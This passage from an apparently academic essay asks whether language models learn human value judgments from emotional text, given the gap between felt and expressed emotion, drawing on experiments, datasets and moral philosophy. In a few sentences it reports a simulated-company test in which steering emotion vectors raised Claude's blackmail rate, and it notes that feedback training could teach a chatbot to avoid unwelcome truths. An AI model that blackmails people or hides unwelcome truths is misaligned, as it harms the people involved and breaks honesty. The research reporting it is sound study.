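This experiment shows that the emotion report affects the choice to punish. Liu and colleagues argue that it also rules out the possibility that the models merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, but it doesn't seem to. A language model bases each new word on the words before it, including its own. If the training text often describes angry people punishing wrongdoers, a model that has just written "valence: −80" should become more likely to choose punishment.

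### Could something other than displays explain the results?

The personas don't explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues repeated the game without them, the models' answers became less like people's. The results stayed similar when the models gave their most likely answer each time instead of sampling from several. However, the personas may have strengthened the correlations between emotion and punishment, because a prompt that describes someone as very sensitive to injustice could produce both a very negative rating and a decision to punish.

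Models may also use rating scales differently from people, just as one person's −40 could correspond to another's −80. This would affect the differences in valence but not the choices, since observers either paid to punish or didn't. If models generally gave extreme answers, they should also do so for other emotions and tasks. Yet the leading models that Shu and colleagues tested often guessed milder words than writers had used. A better test would compare a model's ratings of fear with people's private ratings. If the model just tends to give large numbers, it should rate fear too high, but if it has learned what people display, it should rate fear too low.

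Treating a model's rating of itself as a measure of an internal state has a deeper problem. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight open models to rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared the ratings with probes, which measure the model's internal activity. To build a happiness probe, for instance, they took the difference between a model's average activity when told to respond happily and when told to respond sadly.

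The ratings were only weakly related to the probes' readings from before the question. Even in the combinations of model and state where the two were reliably and positively related, the probe explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 14% for readings taken just after the question. The question itself shifted the readings by about three standard deviations, and so did a question about how long the last answer had been. In 23 of 32 cases, a rating was more closely related to the probe for a different state than to the probe for its own state.

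The ratings usually changed in the expected direction when the researchers artificially strengthened the matching activity, so they weren't meaningless. But a model's rating of −80 after an unfair split may not describe a reaction that existed before the question. The models in this study had at most 27 billion parameters, and none of the four states was anger, so the results may not fully apply to the game. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that their probes might measure something closer to expressed emotion. A probe built from responses that a model wrote to sound happy can't show whether the model learned how happy people feel or how they write.

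Preference tuning is another possible source of the models' strictness. All four models in the game had gone through further training after pretraining. If raters preferred answers that condemn unfairness, tuning could have made the models strict even if the pretraining text was not. But raters may also prefer calm answers, in which case tuning would weaken the emotions the models report. Researchers could test this by having the same model play the game before and after tuning.

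Simple rule-following is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that the models may default to a learned rule of punishing unfairness. Such a rule would produce the jump at 16:14, because that split is already unfair, and it takes no account of cost. The game adapts a well-known economics experiment, so the models' training data may have included the finding that people pay to punish unfair splits, and the models may have treated punishment as the correct answer.

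The points were also worthless to the models. A fairer comparison would include people who play for imaginary points. If these people also punished just as much however many points it took, the models would resemble people saying what they would do, and such statements are common in training text. If the people still punished less when it took more points, imaginary stakes alone couldn't explain the models' behaviour.

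The game is good evidence that these four models didn't reproduce people's private reactions to unfairness. It is much weaker evidence that public displays caused the difference, because a learned rule would produce most of the same results.

### Do newer models behave differently?

The models in the game date from January 2024 to May 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to cost than the other two and behaved more like people overall. If that trend has continued, newer models may weigh the cost of punishment more like people do. This could be because they reason better about trade-offs, even if they have learned nothing more about private feelings.

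Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested newer models on a different task. They took 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added an emotion to each. In one example, the narrator was "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7.

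Positive emotions usually made the models' ratings more favourable, and negative emotions made them less favourable. The effect was largest for Qwen-3-8B, a small model, whose average rating rose by 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. It was much smaller for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a second dataset, adding an emotion changed which of two claims the models judged more reasonable in up to 20% of cases. Human annotators showed no such systematic shifts.

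These results fit the display hypothesis quite well. In ordinary text, people who mention joy are probably describing something acceptable more often than people who mention disgust. A model could learn that association and apply it even when the emotion has nothing to do with the act. The exceptions also fit. Remorse made acts seem more acceptable, perhaps because people often forgive those who express it, and relief made them seem less acceptable.

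The pattern isn't consistent across studies, though. Saim and Jiang mention earlier work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who used dilemmas from the same forum and found that models overlooked emotional cues that human raters relied on. Models may give too much weight to explicit emotion words and too little to emotions the story only implies. The smaller shifts in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash also suggest that capable models can learn when a displayed emotion is irrelevant.

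### The 171 emotion representations

Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 might seem to favour the feeling hypothesis because it found emotion representations inside the model that affect its behaviour. The representations came from about 205,000 of the model's own stories, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The prompt forbade using the emotion's name or direct synonyms. For each emotion, the researchers calculated a vector, a list of numbers describing a pattern of internal activity:

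emotion vector = average activity on stories about that emotion − average activity on stories about the other emotions

The researchers also removed patterns common in neutral conversations. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains that the resulting vectors were similar for similar emotions, and that the main differences between the vectors roughly matched valence and arousal. The model also represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and the vectors for the current speaker overlapped with those from the stories.

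To test whether the vectors affected behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model ran. In a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Doing the opposite lowered it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion.

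All of this could have come from displays alone, because pretraining changes a model only in response to text. If calm people had written every angry post online in exactly the same words, training would have produced the same model with the same 171 vectors. The vectors may still contain information about feelings, because what people write depends partly on what they feel, but their existence doesn't show how much.

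The blackmail result has the same limitation. Novels and news reports often describe desperate people who do drastic things, but rarely describe desperate people who do nothing. A model could therefore learn a much stronger connection between desperation and blackmail than exists in real life.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how much emotional information ordinary word patterns contain. Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". He averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order, and used the result to identify the character's emotion.

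Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt. His method identified the right emotion in 41–51% of the stories he set aside for testing, compared with 8% for random guessing. Banning the emotion's name doesn't prevent this, because stories about grief still have other words in common. The method also worked on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym hardly changed its performance.

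Static vectors are built entirely from which words appear near each other in text, so this is direct evidence that displays are enough to separate many emotions. It doesn't show that Claude's representations are equally simple. Barenholtz didn't test Claude on the same stories, and he notes that his method can't address experiments in which strengthening a vector changes a model's behaviour.

### Are they emotions or concepts of emotions?

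Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the 171 vectors look more like learned concepts than functional emotions. In their view, emotions serve mainly to help people interpret situations and to reorganize how people think and act. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to flee, and these changes last for a while.

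Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude tracks the emotional significance of a conversation, which resembles appraisal. But they point out that brain activity during fear varies between people and between occasions, whereas Anthropic found one consistent vector for each emotion. They also see no sign that the vectors narrow Claude's attention or speed up its decisions. In their view, the vectors influence the next word in the same way as any other feature of the context.

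The argument about consistency isn't decisive, because Sofroniew and colleagues obtained each vector by averaging over many stories. An average exists even if the cases vary widely. A researcher could average brain scans from a thousand frightened people and obtain one "fear pattern" that matched none of the scans well.

The argument about reorganization is stronger, but the evidence is mixed. Goldenberg and Gross say that changes in the type and likelihood of responses would count in favour of emotion, and a rise in blackmail from 22% to 72% is a large change in likelihood. But that rise doesn't show a lasting change in attention or motivation.

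Even a complete answer to their question wouldn't settle which hypothesis is right. A model could have real functional emotions learned from exaggerated displays, and so become "outraged" at a 16:14 split. It could also have only concepts of emotions that are still accurate enough to predict what Ines privately felt. That accuracy matters more to the argument about value than whether the model has emotions of its own.

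### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the two hypotheses more directly by training two copies of the same model. They would ask a large group of people to report privately what they felt about recent events, and also collect what those people wrote publicly about the same events. One copy would train on the private reports and the other on the public posts. The two sets of text would cover the same events and be similar in size, and any later tuning would be identical.

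Both copies would then play the punishment game and predict the private reactions of people whose writing neither had seen. Suppose people privately rate a 16:14 split at −10, while the privately trained copy gives −20 and the publicly trained copy gives −50. The 30 points between the copies would come from the difference between private and public writing. The 10 points between the privately trained copy and people's own ratings would need another explanation, such as a rule against unfairness or a habit of giving large numbers. Both copies would share those influences, so they would be much less likely to explain the 30-point difference.

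Both copies would probably have to start from a model already trained on public text, since nobody has enough private reports to train a capable model from scratch. That shared training could make the copies too similar and hide part of the effect. Private reports also tend to name emotions openly, while posts often only imply them, so the researchers would need to check that the copies had learned different reactions and not just different writing styles.

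Mult²EMo could support a small trial because its participants supplied a public post and described the same event for the researchers. But the trial would miss people who felt something strongly and posted nothing, whose public and private reactions may differ most.

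## Can training data be brought closer to felt emotion?

Researchers can bring small datasets closer to felt emotion by asking people privately what they feel. Experiments haven't yet shown that training on the answers makes models much better at recognizing feelings. For now, private reports are probably more useful for estimating how much the emotion expressed in public text differs from what people feel than for training.

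### Why more text does not help

Suppose each post expresses an emotion with an intensity from 0 to 10:

expressed intensity = felt intensity + display term

The display term is what the writer adds or holds back, so it is positive for exaggeration and negative for restraint. As in the earlier outrage example, a post rated 7 could come from a feeling of 7 shown plainly (7 + 0) or a feeling of 4 exaggerated by 3 (4 + 3). A million posts give a very precise average for expressed intensity, but that average is still the sum of the average feeling and the average display term, both of which are unknown.

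A small sample of private reports can separate them. Suppose researchers pick 200 of the million posts at random and ask the writers how strongly they felt the emotion. The 200 posts average 7 and the private reports average 5, so the display term averages 2. If all million posts average 6.8, then:

average feeling ≈ 6.8 − 2 = 4.8

If the display term has a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 3/√200, or about 0.21, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.4 to 5.2. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops a general version of this method, in which a small trusted sample corrects the errors in a large, cheaply labelled dataset. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that the method needs no assumptions about what causes the errors. However, researchers must know each post's chance of entering the sample. In practice,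 many writers wouldn't reply, and those who did might exaggerate less than the rest.

The 200 private reports already give an average of 5, so adding the million posts doesn't always improve the estimate. If felt and expressed intensity vary equally, this simple correction makes the estimate more precise only when their correlation is above .5. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that a more adaptive version also needs a minimum correlation, which depends on the size of the trusted sample.

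The method also corrects only the average. Even if we know that writers typically exaggerate by 2 points, we still don't know whether Ines did, and a model trains on individual posts like hers.

### When the correction fails

A display term estimated for one group may be wrong for another. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) analyses WRIME, a dataset of 43,200 sentences from Japanese social media in which the writers and three readers each rated eight emotions from 0 to 3. For some sentences, writers rated their anger at least two points higher than readers did, but readers almost never rated it that much higher than writers. In contrast, Brady and colleagues found that observers of American political tweets saw more outrage than the writers reported.

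Part of this contrast may come from the scoring, because the average of three readers' scores seldom reaches an extreme. But if the contrast is real, a correction based on the American tweets would move estimates for the Japanese posts in the wrong direction. Medical researchers have the same problem when they correct measurements for one group of patients using data from another. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* advises them to compare the two groups closely, especially on anything related to the errors.

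Self-reports also have a bias of their own, so the sample actually measures:

expressed intensity − self-report = display term − reporting bias

If Ines felt 4, posted 7 and told the researchers 5, they would estimate her exaggeration at 2 points instead of 3. A larger sample would make the average more precise but would not correct this kind of error.

Researchers can try to replace self-reports with a combination of imperfect measures, but this can fail if the measures share a bias. Farida Said and Jeanne Villaneau give an example in the *Proceedings of Computational Affective Science (CAS) @ LREC 2026*. Language models labelled interviews with French-speaking children, and a statistical method estimated each model's accuracy from how the models' labels agreed. The method estimated GPT-5.2's accuracy for valence at 90.7%, but its accuracy against experts' labels was 71.0%. The models shared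 a tendency to choose "neutral", and the method counted the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy. The experts were also judging the children's feelings from the outside, so 71.0% may not be how often GPT-5.2 was right about what the children felt.

### What each method costs and misses

Other methods change how researchers collect the data in the first place:

| Method | Main cost | Privacy risk | What it leaves unmeasured |
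|---|---|---|---|
| Writers label their own texts | Paying every writer | High for real posts, lower for posts written for a study | Feelings people don't write about |
| People report their feelings repeatedly | Keeping participants for days or weeks | High, since the reports build up a record of one person | Feelings between reports |
| People report their reactions to material | Paying several people per item | Fairly low | Reactions to events in their own lives |
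| Researchers keep every annotator's answer | Little, if several people already label each item | Moderate, if others can link the answers to a worker | Reactions of people who quit |
| Researchers ask sensitive questions indirectly | Much larger samples | Low | Which individuals have the sensitive reaction |
| Researchers record brain or body signals | Equipment and longer sessions | Very high | What the reaction is about |

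### Asking writers what they felt

The best-known early collection of first-party labels is ISEAR, by Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott. It covers seven emotions and, according to *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), contains about 8,000 descriptions of emotional experiences from some 3,000 people. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019) used the same approach with crowdworkers, asking each to describe an event that had caused a given emotion. Because the researchers choose the emotions, such datasets don't show how common each one is or whether anyone would have written about it unprompted.

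*Donate or Create?* (Bagdon, Combs and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of collecting posts with first-party labels. Some participants donated real posts about a given emotion, some wrote new posts for the study, and others submitted their five most recent posts. The full dataset has 2,507 posts by 522 people. Participants who donated or wrote five posts received £4.50, or 90p per post. At that rate, a dataset as large as GoEmotions would cost about £52,000 in payments alone.

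Many people declined to share real posts, often because of privacy. Recent posts were also mostly happy, with joy the strongest emotion, or tied for strongest, in 158 of 199. Fear ranked that high in only four, so researchers would need roughly 50,000 recent posts to find 1,000 where fear did.

Writing new posts exposes participants less than donating existing ones, but it changes what they write about. The new posts were 26% longer than the donated ones, and participants rated the events behind them as more intense. Participants also chose more typical examples of each emotion. People who write about anger for researchers may choose an event that is supposed to make people angry, which would bring back some of the emotional display that first-party labels are meant to avoid.

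### Does training on first-party labels help?

The gains so far are small. Bagdon and colleagues trained text models on 800 donated or 800 newly written posts and tested them on other donated posts. The models reached F1 scores of .41 and .42, while a general-purpose model with no training on these labels scored .45.

The results for Mult²EMo were similar. A model that Bagdon and colleagues trained on 5,760 author-labelled posts scored .51 for emotions, while a general-purpose model without that training scored .49. But the trained model was clearly better at predicting authors' appraisals. This is the most encouraging result for the argument about value, because an appraisal can include the judgement that an event was unfair.

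Training on self-reports can also make a model worse. El-Tawil and colleagues took models trained on observers' ratings of podcasts, trained them further on 2,411 of IEMOCAP's self-rated clips, and tested how well they predicted MuSE speakers' ratings of their own valence. The CCC rose from .32 to .34 for one text model, fell from .31 to .27 for another, and fell from .26 to .04 for the audio model. The models may have learned little about how unrehearsed speakers feel because IEMOCAP's speakers were acting.

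None of these experiments isolates the effect of the labels. The general-purpose models were trained on far more text than the small models they outperformed, and El-Tawil and colleagues changed the recordings as well as the labels. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice on the same posts, once with the writers' labels and once with the readers'. WRIME includes both. The comparison of private and public writing proposed earlier would go further by also changing the text.

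### Asking soon after the event

Experience sampling, which Kross and colleagues used to check Facebook posts, can also provide first-party labels for training. Ye and colleagues note that repeated reports can show fluctuations that later questionnaires miss.

*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) uses data of this kind from American service workers. The training set has 2,764 entries from 137 people. Each entry pairs a rating of valence and arousal with an answer to "How are you feeling?", either a short essay or a list of feeling words. Given rated examples, GPT-5 predicted new ratings with correlations of .67 for valence and .55 for arousal, compared with .56 and .30 for a simple baseline.

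Examples from the same person were hardly more useful than examples from other people. In preliminary tests with another model, the correlation for valence was .65 with the person's own examples and .63 to .66 with other people's. If each person had a stable and unusual way of expressing feelings, their own examples should have helped more.

The high correlations may not carry over to social media, because these workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, whereas Ines was writing for Marek's friends. Repeated questions can also become tedious, and some participants gave the same rating every time.

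### Asking people about their own reactions

Researchers can avoid guessing an author's feelings by showing people something and asking how it makes them feel. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) did this with 61,046 short, silent videos. For each video, workers from a pool of 400 on MTurk chose which of 27 emotions it made them feel. They earned 35 cents per task of 15 videos. With an average of 13 workers per video, total pay comes to only about $18,500.

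The emotion the best model ranked highest was among a video's three strongest in 69% of tests, compared with 36% for always answering "amusement". Each doubling of the number of training videos raised accuracy by only about the same amount. Viewers' reactions to videos are much closer to felt emotion than guesses about what an author felt.

However, parts of the task encouraged conventional or exaggerated answers. To qualify, workers had to pick the "correct" emotion for someone who sees another person stub a toe, which could exclude people with unusual reactions. The intensity slider started at 10, the maximum, so a worker in a hurry would record every chosen emotion as extremely strong. Workers who chose amusement also had to choose a second emotion, whether or not they felt one.

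A second dataset by Mazeika and colleagues reflects private feeling less directly, although they treat it as a measure of wellbeing. Workers saw pairs of videos and chose the one they thought other MTurk workers would find more pleasant, so a worker who disliked puppies could still correctly choose a puppy video by knowing that most people like them. The researchers kept only the pairs on which at least eight of nine workers agreed.

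### Keeping the disagreement

For the first dataset, Mazeika and colleagues trained their models on the whole distribution of reactions to each video, not just the most common one. If two of five people find a joke hurtful and the other three are neutral, the label becomes "40% hurt" instead of "neutral". Emily Öhman and Anna Koufakou report in the *Proceedings of Computational Affective Science (CAS) @ LREC 2026* that models trained on such distributions better reflect how much annotators' labels vary. Training on majority labels may still give higher F1 scores, so a team that looks only at F1 could reject the method that better captures this variation.

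The share of annotators who choose a label is a rough estimate when few people label each text. With 13 annotators, a true share of 40% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The share's meaning also depends on what the annotators were asked. If 40% say that Ines was afraid, this measures their uncertainty about her, not how much fear she felt.

### Asking sensitive questions indirectly

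List experiments hide individual answers, but *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review, found that they reduced social desirability bias in only 52% of experiments. *Nothing but the truth* explains that they also estimate only the share of a group that gives a certain answer. That estimate could correct a dataset's average, but it can't be used to teach a model how one person reacted to a particular joke.

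Another approach, randomized response, uses chance to hide each person's true answer. For example, people who roll a certain number on a die may have to say "yes" whatever the truth is. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested several versions with 6,505 people on MTurk who had a chance to cheat in dice games. The researchers knew who had cheated. Two of the versions produced no less misreporting than direct questions. Researchers have no comparable record of what people felt, so they would find it harder to notice if the method failed for emotions.

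In a third approach, the crosswise model, Tom would read "This joke made me laugh" and "My mother was born between January and March". He would say only whether his two answers are the same. If 10% of workers laughed and 25% have a mother born in those months, the share who answer "the same" is:

.10 × .25 + .90 × .75 = .70

Researchers can calculate from the 70% that 10% laughed. But if a fifth of workers answer at random, the 70% falls to 66%, and the same calculation wrongly gives 18% who laughed. Critics suspect that such errors explain why the method seems to get people to admit things. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) presents evidence that random answers aren't the whole explanation.

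Changing the wording of the question may be more practical for annotation. In the systematic review, face-saving questions, which make an embarrassing answer easier to give, appeared to work better than list experiments. A researcher could tell Tom that many people laugh at jokes they disapprove of, then ask whether he laughed at this one. This would still produce a label for each person and text, but it might also lead some people to report laughing when they hadn't.

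### Using brain signals as feedback

Brain signals could give models feedback that people haven't put into words. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring raters' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals from the scalp, while they evaluate a model's answers. Signs of a negative emotion could then count against an answer. According to the paper, EEG would add little to the cost of a rating session. It also proposes tracking raters' eyes to see which words they were reading when they reacted.

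Existing experiments are much simpler. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) measures blood flow in the brain with light and uses the results to adjust a robot's training. It also describes earlier work, mostly in games and simulated robot tasks, in which EEG detected a typical response when people noticed an error. A wrong turn in a maze is easy to define, but there is no such clear standard for a reply to Ines about Marek's dismissal. A rater's irritation could also be caused by the manager, the chatbot's cold tone or the headset.

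Eye tracking would help narrow down which words annoyed a rater, but not why. A chatbot trained to avoid negative reactions from raters might also learn to avoid unwelcome truths. Raters also have much less control over what a brain recording reveals about them than over what they write on a form.

### When private feeling is the wrong target

Many applications need to predict how readers will react, so the author's private feeling would be the wrong label. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) includes readers' perceptions in its labels for news headlines, which helps an editor who wants to know whether a headline will frighten people. The paper also describes a poetry dataset labeled with the emotion the reader perceives instead of the one the author or a character expresses. *EmoBank* has two sets of labels, so developers can choose the one that fits their purpose.

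People may also have good reasons to keep a feeling private. A customer who hides her anger behind a polite complaint hasn't asked the company to detect it. If Ines asks a chatbot whether a draft of her post sounds too angry, she needs to know how Marek's friends and her manager will read it. Knowing that she fears losing her own job wouldn't help the chatbot answer.

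## How far does the gap weaken the claim that models inherit human perception of value?

The gap between felt and expressed emotion weakens the claim most when it changes which wrongs look worse than others. Exaggeration usually leaves that order intact, but hiding feelings or performing emotion for an audience can reverse it. Even text that recorded every feeling faithfully could at most teach a model which things are good or bad, without giving it the experience of them as good or bad.

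### Who defends or denies the claim

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument that a model could gain access to value secondhand. The argument combines views from two separate debates, one about what emotions reveal and one about what people can learn from testimony.

The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff comes closest to defending the claim that models inherit human perception of value. Falk, in *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, quotes him as saying that language models have a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations. His reason is that a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, while a model "basically knows the Internet". This argument relies on the quantity of material a model learns from, and it concerns moral reasoning rather than emotion. It also assumes that the internet records those experiences accurately.

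The blogger rodney describes, without adopting it, a "permissive view" on which people can gain knowledge from an AI system's statements if the statements are reliable, whatever the system believes. The view does not address an earlier step that derivative access also requires, in which models learn about value from people.

On the other side, *Why machines cannot be moral* draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person who makes it. When Marek says that losing his job was a disgrace, his words have an authority that a chatbot's would lack. But a model could know that the dismissal was unjust without having that authority, so the paper doesn't quite deny that models can inherit human perception of value.

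### What four distortions do to three wrongs

Suppose the manager at Ines's warehouse does three things: he locks a fire exit, dismisses Marek for his own error, and parks in a space reserved for someone else. Suppose also that the perceptual theory is right and that people's average anger, from 0 to 10, matches how bad each act is. A model sees only the posts:

| What shapes the posts | Locked exit | Dismissal | Parking space |
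|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling alone | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Random noise, averaged over many posts | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone exaggerates by half | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Selective silence | 3.6 | 4 | 2 |
| Writers half follow their audience | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

Random noise comes from things like hasty wording or a bad mood. If its standard deviation is 2 points and the model trains on one post about each act, the model will rank the dismissal above the locked exit about 24% of the time. With 100 posts about each, it will almost never make that mistake.

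If everyone exaggerates by the same factor or the same amount, the wrongs keep their order, but the exaggeration can still distort what a model learns. If people tripled their anger, the locked exit and the dismissal would both reach the top of the scale, and the model couldn't distinguish their severity. If everyone instead added 3 points, the posts would average 9, 7 and 5. Assuming that badness adds up, one locked exit (6) is worse than two stolen parking spaces (2 + 2 = 4), but in the posts the two parking spaces (5 + 5 = 10) outweigh the exit (9). A model could therefore rank every single wrong correctly and still give bad advice about which problems to fix first.

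In the silence example, everyone who posts writes exactly what they feel. Of the 100 people who know about the exit, 50 work behind it and feel 10, while the other 50 work elsewhere and feel 2. Most of those at risk are afraid of losing their jobs, and only 5 of them post, compared with 20 of the others. The average in the posts is then:

(5 × 10 + 20 × 2) / 25 = 3.6

Everyone feels the same about the other two acts, so their averages don't depend on who posts. The exit falls below the dismissal only if the people at risk are less than a third as likely to post as the others. The Reddit members who believed they were in the minority were half as likely to post as the majority. At that ratio, the exit would average about 4.7 and still rank highest.

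Writers who follow their audience express a mixture of what they feel and what their followers reward:

expressed = (1 − *a*) × felt + *a* × rewarded

Here *a* is the weight they give to the audience. Suppose followers find fire exits dull and like photographs of badly parked cars, so the anger they reward is 2 for the exit, 5 for the dismissal and 8 for the parking space. The true order holds as long as *a* is below .4. At .4 all three acts come out at 4.4, and at any higher weight, such as .5, the order is completely reversed.

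Nobody has measured *a*. Brady and colleagues found that likes and shares had a small effect, which suggests that the pull is weak, at least in the short term. Following an audience is also harmless when the audience's tastes match the seriousness of the wrongs. If followers gave a reward of 8 for the exit and 2 for the parking space, writers who followed them would still put the exit first.

### If expression tracks reward

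The audience example raises a strong objection. If people express anger because it earns approval, then a model that learned the data perfectly would learn which things people gain approval for condemning. Its judgments of value would be right only where the approved reaction happened to be the correct one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for the idea that people can train their emotions to detect moral facts. A novice nurse who treats sick babies can check her judgements against whether the babies get better. Someone who makes a mistaken moral judgement mostly gets feedback from other people, which can show that they disapprove but not that their disapproval is merited. Likes and the raters' choices that developers use in preference tuning have the same limitation.

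Being right by luck isn't enough for knowledge. Milona and Naar give the example of a person whose brain lesion makes them hallucinate a red apple where there really is one. The person's belief is true and may be justified, but they don't know that the apple is there. A model that condemns Marek's dismissal only because such condemnations are popular is in a similar position. One way to check is to ask whether Marek's friends would have written the same posts, for the same rewards, if he had made the error himself and nearly killed someone. If they would have, the posts are no evidence that the dismissal was unjust.

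The more that expressed emotion follows reward, the more of the data this objection covers. It clearly applies to people who run political pages for money without knowing who leads the party. It applies much less to writers who go against what their circle believes. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (Hutton, 2023) discusses Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man thought that social progress sometimes justified executions. Then he watched one in Paris, heard the head fall into the box, and concluded that the execution was wrong even if everyone since the creation of the world had found it necessary.

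Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does, so Hutton argues that new facts can't explain why he changed his mind, but that Tolstoy's emotions probably can. Accounts like this are more likely to reflect what the writer perceived than what others wanted to hear, although people who change their minds may also be writing for a new audience. Such accounts are also rare, so they may have little effect on a model that mainly learns common patterns.

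A model could sometimes separate the two influences by comparing audiences. Suppose the parking story also appears in a group that rewards no anger, and the posts there average 1 instead of 5. The rewards differ by 8 points and the posts by 4, so *a* is .5, and the writers' actual anger is 1/.5 = 2. This works only if writers in both groups are equally angry and the model can identify what each audience rewards. A crawled page often doesn't include that information.

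### Does the writer have to mean it?

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution, because she thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils come to know things about evolution that she doesn't believe. Perhaps a model can learn about injustice in the same way, from writers who don't feel the outrage they express.

The teacher's statements are reliable because she takes them from science, and her lessons would change if the science did. Some insincere outrage is reliable in the same way. A colleague who copies Ines's condemnation without feeling anything is still passing on a reaction to a real injustice. Condemnation is not reliable in this way when it comes from someone who would have condemned the manager whatever he had done.

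The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, and a person who talks "bullshit", who is indifferent to it. A reader can correct for a writer who always adds 3 points of anger, just as they could correct for a liar who always says the opposite of what is true. But if a writer's anger doesn't depend on the wrong at all, no correction will let the reader work out from it how bad the wrong was.

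Some critics of Lackey's example point out that the person the teacher learned about evolution from did know about it. If they are right, insincere people can pass knowledge on but can't be its only source. Supporters of the perceptual theory should accept the same condition for knowledge of value. Milona (2023), in *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism*, writes that testimony about value is a source of knowledge because experiences of value are.

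Lackey's case therefore implies that much copied and exaggerated outrage can still pass on a perception of value, provided that it started with someone who saw a real wrong. This doesn't extend to rage bait about an event that never happened, and copies of Ines's post still aren't independent evidence.

### Can edited expression be better than raw feeling?

So far, expression has been judged by how closely it matches feeling. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith give reasons to doubt that standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume observed that people naturally share the feelings of those close to them, yet can also approve of the virtues of strangers and even enemies. People correct their first reactions because they would otherwise keep contradicting each other. Marek's best friend and the manager's brother, for example, could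 never agree about the dismissal if each only reported his own feelings. Hume thought that moral language pushes people towards a "common point of view", from which they set aside their own interests and consider how a person's character affects those around them.

In Smith's version, people want others to sympathize with them, so they try to bring their emotions to a level that an imagined spectator, informed and impartial, could share.

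On either account, the record is sometimes better when people leave out some of what they felt. Ines's fear was about her own job, so a post that omits it may show the wrong done to Marek more clearly. The colleague who felt relief because he had never liked Marek might mislead readers by reporting that relief faithfully.

However, the benefit depends on which readers the writer has in mind. Ines wrote for Marek's friends, who are far from impartial, and she left out the manager's error, so strangers who read her post were not well informed. A calm tone doesn't guarantee impartiality either, since a company's polite statement about the dismissal can be as one-sided as an angry post.

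Hume and Smith also meant more than a change of wording, such as deleting two swear words. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, whom the encyclopedia cites, interprets Smith's process as regulating emotion by shifting attention and reconsidering what the act means.

The spectator also needs something to sympathize with. In Smith's theory, people judge whether an act deserves blame partly by sympathizing with the resentment of those it affects. If the workers behind the locked exit say nothing, even a fair reader may never consider how they feel. Sophie de Grouchy, who developed a related theory in 1798, thought that privileged people who had missed the "school of pain and adversity" would lack compassion. This suggests that a spectator can't easily grasp suffering through imagination alone. So although Hume and Smith offer a good answer to the complaint that writers restrain themselves, they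 don't offer one to the complaint that some people never write.

### When do errors average out?

Hagendorff's appeal to the size of the internet works only if people's errors are largely independent. If any two posts about the same act have errors with a correlation of ρ, then *n* posts are worth only:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent posts. With a correlation of 0, a thousand posts are worth a thousand. With a correlation of .1, a thousand are worth 9.9, and a million are worth 10.

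In the warehouse example, suppose each post is typically off by 2 points and errors about the two acts are unrelated. A model trained on ten independent posts about each act would still rank the locked exit above the dismissal about 99% of the time. But if errors in posts about the same act had a correlation of .5, the model would get the order wrong about 16% of the time, however much text it was trained on.

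Errors become correlated when they share a cause, such as the same popular post, the same followers or the same culture. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training mainly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that this skew may persist even in multilingual settings.

Adding posts from other communities can help more than adding posts from the same one. Suppose the correlation of .5 holds within each of ten communities, and their errors are unrelated. If the model weights the communities equally and has plenty of posts from each, the 16% chance of a wrong order falls below 0.1%. The gain disappears if all ten have the same incentives, for example because their members all post on platforms that rank by engagement.

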